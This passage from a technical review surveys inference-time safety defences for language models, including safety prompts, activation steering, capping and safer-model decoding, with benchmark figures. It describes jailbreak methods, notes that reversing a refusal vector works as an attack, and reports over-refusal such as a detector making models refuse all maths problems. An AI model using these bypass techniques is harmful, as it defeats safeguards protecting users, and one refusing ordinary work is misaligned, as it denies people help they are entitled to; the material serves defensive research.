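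They first tried this without training, then fine-tuned the models on examples of good lookups and followed that with reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe and helpful responses. The trained version therefore isn't purely an inference-time intervention. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Safe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% |
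| Rule lookup, untrained | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Rule lookup, trained | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Without training, access to the rules made the model much safer and much more cautious. On the hardest set of harmless requests, from OR-Bench, refusals rose from 15.1% to 71.7%. Training removed most of the added caution. It brought refusals on that set down to 5.2%, but the harmless training requests came from the same benchmark family. On the other four sets, the trained model still refused slightly more often than the original model, averaging 4.1% against 2.6%.

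The same family of guard models, Qwen3Guard, supplied the training rewards and graded the final responses, so the model may partly have learned to write responses that these guard models rate highly. Training also lowered the average score on five reasoning tests, covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, to 80.8%, compared with 83.2% for the untrained lookup version. Each lookup also requires another round of generation.

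Getting a model to consult rules selectively was difficult. Ordinary reinforcement learning encouraged it to look them up too often. When the researchers added a small penalty for lookups on harmless requests, a 4B model stopped consulting the rules for those requests within 50 training steps. The researchers instead gave more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer among the model's attempts at a request, looking up the rules or answering directly.

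### Why the text stays fluent

Adding safety instructions to the prompt doesn't change the decoding method. The model still samples every token from its own distribution given its context, so the instructions never force an improbable word into a sentence. But the KL divergence from the model without the instructions can be large, for example when a refusal becomes the most likely response to a request the model would otherwise have answered. The divergence then reflects a change in what the model says, and the refusal can be as well written as the answer it replaced.

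This argument is based on how the methods work, since none of the three papers measured perplexity. An instruction can still affect the style of a response. For example, goal prioritization made answers shorter. But the main drawbacks are unnecessary refusals, extra tokens and, when another model has to assess the request, a delay before the answer starts.

### Competition within the context

The instruction can influence the model only as part of its context, where it competes with the user's text. Chat systems mark the developer's text (the system prompt) separately from the user's, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. This is called the instruction hierarchy. But *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) observes that models tend to treat all parts of the input equally. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that separating system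 and user prompts did not reliably make models prioritize the system prompt, even in simple formatting conflicts such as whether to answer in English or French.

A jailbreak can be seen as user text that overrides a safety instruction. Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts written to defeat goal prioritization. One included an apology for an earlier oversight and a request that the model put the user's questions first. The prompts raised attack success on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%. The increase is modest, but four fixed prompts are a weaker test than an automated search. In the retest by Mia and colleagues, TAP, an attack that repeatedly refines its prompt, still succeeded 14% of the time against goal prioritization.

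A model that follows instructions well can follow both the defence and the attack more closely. This may be why the larger Vicuna models benefited more from goal prioritization and were also more vulnerable without it. Repeating the safety instruction, or moving it closer to the answer by inserting hidden text in mid-response, doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) attributes such failures to the model's internal processing, which can give the user's request too much weight relative to the system prompt.

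## Steering the model's internal activations

A safety instruction affects a model only by changing its activations, and the user's text changes them too. A developer can skip the instruction and change the activations directly while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one or more layers. This adds nothing to the prompt and takes very little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, so most published tests use models with downloadable weights.

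### Finding and adding a safety direction

A token's activations at one layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the activations for harmful and harmless prompts tend to fall in different regions, the difference between the regions gives a direction in which to shift the activations.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, describe a standard way to find it. The developer runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and records the activation h at the last token of each prompt. The direction is then

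v = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, such as their topics, and keeps what separates the two groups. The developer computes v at many layers and keeps the version that controls refusals best on a separate set of prompts. The vector points towards the harmful prompts. A safety-trained model refuses those prompts, so moving an activation towards them makes a refusal more likely.

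During generation, the developer replaces h at the chosen layers with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. In a toy case with two dimensions, if h is (2, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 1, the steered activation is (2.6, 1.8). Some methods add the vector at every token, others only at the end of the prompt. A negative α pushes away from refusal, so anyone who can run the model this way can also use the vector as an attack.

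### Why strong steering damages text

The layers after the intervention learned during training to process the kinds of activations that earlier layers produce, and a large α gives them activations unlike those. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes natural activations as lying on or near a manifold, a thin surface within the much larger space of possible activations. A short step along v stays close to this surface, but a long one leaves it, and the later layers then turn the activation into tokens unreliably.

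*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as the steering strength α increased, the intended effect levelled off while perplexity and repetition rose sharply. The researchers limited the problem by rescaling each steered activation to its original length and restricting how far it could move along v.

The manifold account is plausible but unsettled. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) says only that steering "possibly" fails for this reason, though it offers some support. It describes a model whose layers keep only the strongest components of an internal code and can therefore discard unfamiliar ones. As steering got stronger, that model lost fluency more slowly than an ordinary one, although its architecture could have helped in other ways.

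Standard measurements can miss the damage steering does to a model's text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) points out that a model stuck in a loop can have low perplexity because its text is very predictable. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B could collapse without a matching decline on tests of knowledge or fluency. The collapse came earlier when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Steering can also change the length of responses. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, but steering towards honesty left length stable.

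### How much steering to apply

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived how safety and helpfulness should change with the size of the steering vector, r. If v has length 1, r is the same as α. They score safety from −1, when every response is unsafe, to +1, when every response is safe. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a question that has nothing to do with the steered behaviour. With S₀ and P₀ as the scores before steering,

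safety ≥ tanh(a·r + arctanh(S₀))

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + b²r²/2))

Here a measures how well the vector separates safe answers from unsafe ones, b measures how much noise it adds to unrelated answers, and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that loosens the bound. The function tanh is nearly linear in the middle and flattens as its value approaches −1 or +1, so away from those extremes the guaranteed safety gain is roughly proportional to r. When r is near zero, the loss of helpfulness is proportional to r², so doubling a small r roughly doubles the guaranteed gain but quadruples the loss.

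The square comes from how softmax transforms noise. Suppose steering raises the logit of one wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers that of another by 0.5. Softmax multiplies the first answer's weight by 1.65 and the second's by 0.61. These average 1.13, so the two changes nearly cancel but leave the wrong answers with 13% more weight overall. Halving the changes to 0.25 reduces that gain to 3%.

These values come from applying the formulas to a model with S₀ = −0.5 and P₀ = 0.8, with a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 1. The values of a and b are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues fitted to Llama 2 13B models.

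| Size of vector (r) | Safety, at least | Helpfulness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The derivation needs three assumptions:

- The change in the network's final layer grows in proportion to r.
- That change favours every safe answer over every unsafe one by at least a fixed margin.
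- On unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to right and wrong answers.

In Llama 2 13B, the first held for small vectors, and the noise in the third looked approximately normal. The second was harder to confirm. Direct estimates of a ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, whereas fitting the formula to the measured safety scores gave 0.5 to 3. Still, the curves had about the right shape. For every behaviour tested, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the behaviour score. The same vectors modestly lowered the probability of correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

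The result supports using small vectors, with some reservations. The helpfulness formula is an upper bound, so it proves that large vectors reduce helpfulness, but the evidence that small ones do little harm comes from the experiments. A small vector also has little effect when a jailbreak has made the model almost certain to comply. If S₀ is −0.99 in the example above, a vector of size 1 is guaranteed to raise it only to −0.93.

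The third assumption also leaves out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Steering the model towards refusal does not have a random effect on its answer to a question about killing a Python process, and over-refusal on such questions might well grow as fast as safety does.

### Adjusting a twentieth of the state

If noise in unrelated dimensions causes the loss, changing fewer dimensions should reduce it. Shen, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024). They used principal component analysis instead of subtracting means to find a safety direction, the direction along which the activations vary most. They kept the 5% of its entries with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and added the result to the activations at the last token of the prompt.

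They tested nine models against ten kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful requests. To measure usefulness, they compared answers to the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval with those of the original model, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. These are seven of the models:

| Model | Attack success | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 46.8% → 20.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 44.7% → 4.5% | 51.6% |
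| Llama-3-8B | 31.1% → 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% → 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.5% → 21.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6% → 0.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 37.3% → 6.1% | 52.8% |

The published figures for the other two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, are nearly identical under every defence, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Both sets show attack success falling from 70.8% to 28.2%, with a win rate of 52.0%.

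The Self-Reminder instructions had win rates between 39.4% and 50.1% on the same nine models and usually stopped fewer attacks. Jailbreak Antidote also had the shortest runtime per query of all the defences compared.

On Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting 5% of the dimensions gave nearly the same balance of safety and usefulness as adjusting all of them. In a further test that varied the strength of the adjustment, adjusting all dimensions made the win rate drop sharply, while adjusting 5% made models much safer with little loss. Adjusting only 0.5% had too little effect. Randomly selected dimensions usually did worse than the largest ones, so it matters which dimensions are adjusted as well as how many.

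Shen and colleagues conclude that models encode safety sparsely, but the largest entries carry far more than 5% of the vector's length, so the push is larger than the percentage suggests. Raising α still lowered the win rate as the models became more cautious. AlpacaEval contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a good score on it is weak evidence about over-refusal.

### Removing toxicity, and sometimes coherence

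Besides controlling refusal, developers use steering to reduce abusive language, where the model should keep writing but in different words. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break an activation into interpretable features like those traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with its own direction. The researchers fed in profane and derogatory words, noted which features became active, and subtracted the directions of the relevant ones during generation.

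They compared three rules for when to subtract a toxic feature. Constant steering acts on every token. Per-input steering acts on the whole sequence if any token activates a toxic feature above a threshold. Per-token steering acts only on the tokens that exceed the threshold. A strength of 1 means subtracting the feature at the highest level it reached on the autoencoder's training data, so even the lower settings are substantial.

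The two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, each continued 1,199 prompts likely to provoke toxic text. Such prompts can raise perplexity by themselves, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate the coherence of 250 continuations instead.

Constant steering at layer 5 reduced GPT-2's toxicity almost to zero at strengths of 2 and above. But nearly all its output was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, so the low toxicity scores mean very little. Conditional steering, per input or per token, largely preserved GPT-2's fluency but removed less toxicity. Gemma stayed about as fluent as it was without steering, even when constant steering lowered its toxicity to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, in every setting except per-input steering at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5.

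Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate steering better because it is larger or because its autoencoder is a different type. They didn't separate the two effects. The continuations were also only 20 tokens long, so errors had little time to accumulate.

Scores on seven standard benchmarks barely changed for either model, even at the maximum steering strength. The largest drop was about 6%, for GPT-2 on a set of yes-or-no questions. GPT-2 could therefore still pick correct answers at a strength that left it unable to write a coherent sentence. Goyal and colleagues infer that steering disturbed word choice but left the underlying knowledge intact.

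Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, steered individual attention heads instead of whole layers. They scored each head on how far its activity seemed both necessary and sufficient for toxic output, and changed only the highest-scoring heads. These results are for completions of toxic sentences from ParaDetox, and GPT-4o-mini rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model and setting | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
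|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 heads, α = 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 heads, α = 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 heads, α = 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| 18 heads, α = 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| 18 heads, α = 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Moderate settings kept perplexity close to the original, but only aggressive settings nearly eliminated toxicity, and those raised perplexity sharply. The α that preserves fluency also differs between models. An α of 5 hardly affected Llama's text with any number of heads tested, but ruined Mistral's once it was applied to 18 heads.

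Two people also rated 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. At a moderate setting of 36 heads and an α of 5, Llama's toxicity fell modestly, from 0.240 to 0.184, and its fluency fell slightly, from 1.89 to 1.79.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Goyal and colleagues' conditional rules intervene only when text shows signs of toxicity. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) applied the same idea to refusals with a method called CAST. CAST uses a condition vector to detect the kind of request the developer wants to block, and adds a refusal vector only if it detects one. Otherwise, according to *PatchBench* (2026), generation continues without refusal steering.

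The detector computes the cosine similarity between the current activation and the condition vector, then compares it with a threshold. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the detector uses the earlier layers and, to save computation, runs only while the model processes the prompt. The developer chooses the layer and threshold that best separate a sample of harmful prompts from a sample of harmless ones.

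A request that doesn't trigger the detector gets exactly the answer the original model would have given, so in principle conditional steering affects neither its fluency nor its helpfulness. But this relies on the detector, which can be badly wrong about requests unlike those in the samples. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that when CAST was tested on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to 0% on every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the detector classified most of the problems as harmful, and the model refused to solve them. Including mathematics among the harmless samples might have prevented this failure, but a developer can't anticipate every kind of request.

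Checking only the prompt also misses harm that becomes apparent later, as when Haiku detected the bomb request partway through its answer. Per-token steering continues checking during generation, but it may intervene in the middle of a sentence.

### Capping an activation instead of adding to it

Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that were already far enough along. Activation capping moves only the ones that fall short. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several authors from Anthropic, use this rule:

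h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along v, which has length 1. Capping keeps this product from falling below τ, so the cap is a floor despite its name. In the earlier toy example, h·v is 2.0 for the activation (2, 1). If τ is 2.5, capping moves the activation to (2.3, 1.4), where h·v is exactly 2.5. For an activation of (4, 2), h·v is already 4.0, so capping doesn't change it, while steering with α = 1 would raise h·v to 5.0.

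The vector v in this case is the Assistant Axis, not a refusal direction. To find it, Lu and colleagues recorded models' activations as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions in each. They then subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. Models drifted away from the assistant end of the axis in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or when users pressed them about the model's own consciousness. This drift made harmful responses more likely but not inevitable, since some other personas are harmless.

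The researchers collected activations from both role-play and default responses and set τ to the 25th percentile of their positions along the axis. This is close to the average for the default assistant, so capping raises a low activation only to a level the model often reaches by itself. That probably helps keep the text fluent, although the activation's other dimensions don't change to match. The researchers capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

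Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. It did not lower overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping also changed some long conversations. In one, uncapped Llama ended up endorsing a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it responded to signs of distress by suggesting that the user talk to other people.

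These results are good for such a light intervention, but the researchers picked the best setting from a sweep using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so it may do less well on new ones. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction still leaves a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The benchmarks also don't measure over-refusal directly. Evidence from ordinary steering along the same axis is somewhat encouraging, because the steered models mostly still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama suggested a boycott when asked, in the role of an eco-extremist, how to disrupt a business.

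The floor may also suit only English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B. Only the English default state lay above the English floor. Capping would therefore alter the model's default behaviour in all 30 other languages, most of all in those with the least text online. The axis also varied by language. Its cosine similarity to the English axis was 0.91 for Spanish and 0.38 for Swahili. Yoo and colleagues didn't test how capping affects the text in these languages.

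### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering can change more than the developer intended even when the text stays fluent. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and refusal, in three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They first found the range of strengths at which each vector caused no degeneration in the text. Within that range, they steered one behaviour at a time and had another model score all 67 from 1 to 4.

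Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed it by less than 0.01. The model's expansiveness explained much of the pattern, since vectors that increased initiative or depth of explanation also tended to reduce conciseness. But some effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

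Steering can weaken safety as a side effect. Li and colleagues steered six models towards traits with no obvious link to refusal. In Qwen 14B, a vector for self-awareness raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Across the study, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even vectors for following instructions or writing in a data format made refusals less likely at the start of a response. With attacks that adapt to the model, success rates reached 99%.

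Li and colleagues trace the problem to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it helped a jailbreak that dictates the opening of the response, with correlations of −0.92 or stronger. Removing the overlapping part of the vector consistently reduced the effect. This suggests measuring the overlap as a quick check before using a vector.

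Ong and colleagues found that this check fails across a much wider set of behaviours, where similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. However, Li and colleagues measured success under a jailbreak, while Ong and colleagues scored responses to mostly ordinary and borderline requests. Removing the overlap may therefore still be worthwhile, but a small overlap doesn't show that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method, which estimates how a vector's influence spreads through later layers, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. The method is useful for deciding what to test first, but too unreliable to replace testing the steered model itself.

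## Reweighting the next token with a second, safer model

Steering changes the computation that produces a model's token probabilities. A developer can instead adjust the probabilities directly, but this requires some guide to which tokens are safer. The guide could be, for example, a learned score for how safe the response is likely to become, or a second language model trained to be safer. With a second model, both models process the same text, and the system shifts probability towards the tokens to which the safer model assigns higher probability.

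### Experts and anti-experts

The idea is older than ChatGPT. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used it to make GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-2 on public comments that people had labelled for toxicity. One copy, the expert, learned from about 1.4 million non-toxic comments. The other, the anti-expert, learned from about 160,000 toxic ones. At every token, all three models compute logits, and the system combines them:

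new logits = original + α × (expert − anti-expert)

The method multiplies each token's original probability by (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability) to the power α, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the expert gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert gives it 0.2. The ratio is 0.5, so with α = 2 the token's probability falls to a quarter of its original value before rescaling. If both models give a token the same probability, its original probability stays the same before rescaling. As a result, whatever toxic and non-toxic comments have in common, such as grammar and the general style of online comments, largely cancels out.

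To keep the text fluent, the system discards every token outside GPT-2's top-p set before making the adjustment, so the two extra models can only affect the choice among tokens that are already plausible under GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless openings, generating 25 short continuations of each. In this table, toxicity is the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, and perplexity is measured with a larger GPT-2 model.

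| Source of the text | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 with the anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 with both | 0.128 | 32.4 |

Using both models gave the least toxic text, which was also more fluent than the text from either partial version. Perplexity still rose by about a quarter, although human raters who compared samples found the text as fluent as GPT-2's. Varying α produced a smooth trade-off curve, and the researchers chose α = 2 after seeing the curve.

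The extra models could be smaller than the one they guided. With experts based on GPT-2 Small, toxicity was slightly lower (0.118) and perplexity higher (38.2). The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could access only through an interface showing the 100 most likely tokens.

### SafeDecoding

A toxic word can turn up anywhere in a text, so DExperts adjusts every token. Whether a model will refuse a request, however, is usually settled in the first few words. SafeDecoding, by Xu and colleagues, uses this to defend against jailbreaks. One such attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. When Vicuna-7B was attacked this way, "Sure" was by far the most likely first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin refusals, still ranked near the top. A defence could therefore produce a refusal without forcing in a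 very unlikely word.

The expert is a fine-tuned copy of the original model. The researchers collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the refusals. Fine-tuning on them took less than a minute. The researchers avoided public datasets because refusals in another model's style would have made the expert's first tokens too different from the original's. The two models would then have shared few likely tokens, and the system might have picked a token that was ungrammatical or meaningless in context.

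At each treated position, the system takes the k most likely tokens from each model and increases k until the two lists share at least c tokens. The shared tokens are the candidates. If p is a candidate's probability in the original model and p′ is its probability in the expert, its new value is

p + α × (p′ − p)

Here is an invented case with three candidates, for a harmful request whose jailbreak works on the original model:

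| Token | Original | Expert | α = 0.5 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | −1.45 |
| I | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| As | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.20 |

With α = 0.5, "I" becomes more likely than "Sure", so greedy decoding starts with "I". Random sampling would still choose "Sure" more than 40% of the time.

On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, and the original model gives "Here" 0.70, "Sure" 0.20 and "I" 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.66, 0.20 and 0.14. With α = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.68, 0.20 and 0.12, close to the original's. If the models agreed exactly, the formula would return the original probabilities for any α.

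When α is between 0 and 1, the result is a blend of the two models, and at 1 it is the expert's own distribution. Above 1, the formula continues past the expert, moving further from the original model in the same direction. Xu and colleagues used α = 3. Some values can then be negative, as the last column shows, so they are no longer probabilities. Applying softmax to that column gives 0.02, 0.87 and 0.11. The researchers used greedy decoding, where only the order matters, and "I" comes first with or without softmax.

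A high α also magnifies small differences between the models' predictions on harmless requests. In the recipe example, α = 3 raises the probability of "I" from 0.10 to 0.22 and lowers that of "Here" to 0.58. "Here" is still the most likely token, but a slightly more cautious expert could have changed that.

### Why only the first two tokens

SafeDecoding adjusts the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest alone. Xu and colleagues say that adjusting every token would be slow, because both models would have to run throughout, and could make the answers too cautious.

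The caution comes from the expert, which was fine-tuned only on refusals and tends to refuse harmless requests too. On its own, Vicuna's expert scored 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 6.70 for the original model. If the system applied this expert at every token, any token could turn a harmless answer into a refusal, and coherence pressure would then make the refusal likely to continue.

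The researchers tested five models against six kinds of jailbreak. These are simple averages of the attack success rates they published:

| Model | Without SafeDecoding | With SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 4% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 10% | 1% |
| Guanaco-7B | 85% | 9% |
| Falcon-7B | 82% | 6% |
| Dolphin-Llama2-7B | 92% | 56% |

Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, and the researchers had to instruct it to refuse before they could collect any refusals for its expert. DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside a fictional scenario, succeeded every time on Dolphin, with or without SafeDecoding.

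Answer quality changed little in these tests. On Just-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 800 instructions from 1 to 5, the scores for helpfulness and depth fell by about 5% or less on Vicuna and Llama2. Vicuna's score for clarity, Just-Eval's closest measure of fluency, rose from 4.78 to 4.84. Generation took 3% longer per token on Llama2 and 7% on Vicuna.

The combination also stopped more attacks than the expert did alone. PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 18% of the time against Vicuna's expert and 4% against SafeDecoding, possibly because α = 3 makes refusal more likely than it is under the expert alone. Using the expert as a classifier, by asking it whether a request was harmful, worked much less well, and DeepInception still succeeded against Vicuna 98% of the time. Evidently, a fine-tuned model's probabilities can reflect caution that is missing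 from its answer to a direct question.

### A small model that also speeds up generation

SafeDecoding's expert is as large as the model it protects, so protecting a very large model means fine-tuning and running a second one of the same size. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, replaced the expert with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with the same vocabulary as Llama2. They fine-tuned it to refuse even when the response already has a harmful beginning.

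The small model can also save time through speculative sampling. It drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is much quicker than generating them one by one. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that fails the check.

Simply putting TinyLlama into SafeDecoding's formula did not work. A high α ruined Llama2-13B's answers to maths problems, and a low α left the model unsafe. TinyLlama's predictions differ from the larger model's both because it is safer and because it is less capable, and a fixed α can't separate the two effects.

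Wang and colleagues therefore let the system switch between two modes based on the match ratio, which is the share of the small model's recent drafts that the system has accepted. If it accepted six of the last seven, the ratio is 0.86. The average ratio was clearly higher for maths problems than for harmful requests, especially early in the response.

When the ratio is high, the system prioritises usefulness by choosing among tokens that both models rank highly. If these include none of the large model's top choices, it uses the large model's own list. When the ratio is low, it accepts the top tokens of either model and gives more weight to the small model, TinyLlama. This keeps a refusal possible after a harmful answer has begun, when the large model may rank refusal tokens too low for them to appear on a shared list. The text may be less fluent, because TinyLlama can now introduce words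 to which the large model assigns a low probability. But this should happen mostly on harmful requests, where a slightly awkward refusal does little harm.

In one test, the researchers supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and had Llama2-13B continue. The method cut attack success from 32.4% to 5.5%. Helpfulness on Just-Eval fell only slightly, from 4.40 to 4.36, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. Generation took 29% less time per token than without any defence.

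They also measured over-refusal by Llama2-7B on XSTest, with a language model as the judge. The model wrongly refused 20.0% of the harmless requests on its own, 28.4% with SafeDecoding and 20.8% with the new method.

### Strength that follows disagreement

SafeDecoding uses the same α for every request, while *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength according to how differently two small models respond to the request. One is a model of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the other is a copy of it fine-tuned for safety. The method adds the difference between their logits to those of the large model, which is the DExperts formula with the untuned small model as the anti-expert. Because the two small models are about equally capable, subtracting one from the other should mostly leave the effect of the safety training. This avoids much of the problem that arose when Llama2-13B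 was paired with TinyLlama.

The strength at token number t is

α = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05 × (t − 1))

where d measures how far the two small models differ in the probabilities they give to a fixed list of tokens associated with refusals. If d is 0.5 at the first token, α is 9.9. If d is only 0.01, as it might be for a harmless request, α is just under 1. The last factor makes the adjustment fade, so a d of 0.5 at token 21 gives an α of only 3.7.

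On Qwen2-7B, average attack success over seven jailbreaks fell from 68% to 1%, while the average Just-Eval score fell from 4.338 to 4.322. In the same tests, SafeDecoding cut attack success to 13% and the Just-Eval score to 3.917. The gap in quality was wider on a Llama3-8B model with its safety training removed, where SafeDecoding cut the Just-Eval score from 4.36 to 2.74. SafeDecoding may work less well on newer models than on those it was designed on, but tests run by a rival are not the most neutral evidence.

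Some of the published figures for SecDecoding may also be wrong. Its average Just-Eval score on Llama3-8B is listed as 3.795, but the five scores behind it average 4.195. Wang and colleagues also report success with GPT-3.5, but nearly all the numbers in the GPT-3.5 table are identical to those for Qwen2-7B, probably because of a copying error.

The method is slow by itself because it has to run three models. Qwen2-72B generated text at 0.68 times its normal speed, and a 70B Llama3 model at 0.32 times. When the small safe model also drafted tokens for speculative sampling, the speeds rose to 1.51 and 1.00 times normal.

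### Forcing a single token

In the invented example, SafeDecoding's only effect is to produce the token "I". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system could write that token without the second model. Their method, D-STT, collects 72 refusals from the model it is protecting and counts their first tokens. All the refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B began with "I", as did 87.5% of those from Llama2-7B. The system then draws the first token of every response in proportion to these counts, and the model writes the rest normally.

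Forcing "I" does not force a refusal, since plenty of helpful answers can start with it too. The method relies on the model's own safety training to continue with a refusal when the request is harmful. Forcing more of the refusal leaves less room for a helpful answer, as a test on Llama2 showed:

| Tokens forced | Fall in average Just-Eval score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 23.5% |

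Forcing a second token had no effect on the average harmfulness of responses to attacks, and forcing four reduced it by only about 3%. This is the most direct evidence that intervening on more tokens can make a model less useful for very little gain in safety, though forcing a token is cruder than reweighting it.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of eight jailbreaks fell from 51% to 15%. Accuracy on maths problems stayed at 87.5%, but the share of programming tasks the model solved fell from 72.0% to 63.4%, even after the researchers removed the introductory sentence that the forced "I" had produced. They describe the loss on code and maths as extremely marginal, which seems to understate a drop of more than eight points on code. On Gemma-2, refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose from 12.0% to 20.8%.

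Still, D-STT added only 2% to Llama2's generation time, and it worked on Gemma-2. SafeDecoding so often ended Gemma-2's responses before they contained anything meaningful that Gu and colleagues reported no SafeDecoding scores for that model.

### Models with different vocabularies

D-STT needs a model that can already refuse harmful requests. Developers often fine-tune models for medicine or finance, which can weaken their refusals, and the best available safe model may come from another family whose tokens don't match. A word that is one token in the first model may be two in the second, and the same token number can stand for unrelated text in each, so the system can't directly combine the two lists of probabilities.

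*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) matches tokens by their text, so the two models can have different vocabularies. At each position where it intervenes, the system converts the safe model's 50 most likely tokens to text and looks up each one in the specialist's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, its new value is the average of the two models' probabilities. If it would take several tokens, the system drops it. This happened to roughly 12% of the safe model's tokens when the two models came from different families.

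The system uses the mixed probabilities to write the first six tokens of three versions of the response. The specialist then completes all three on its own, and a small judge model picks the safest.

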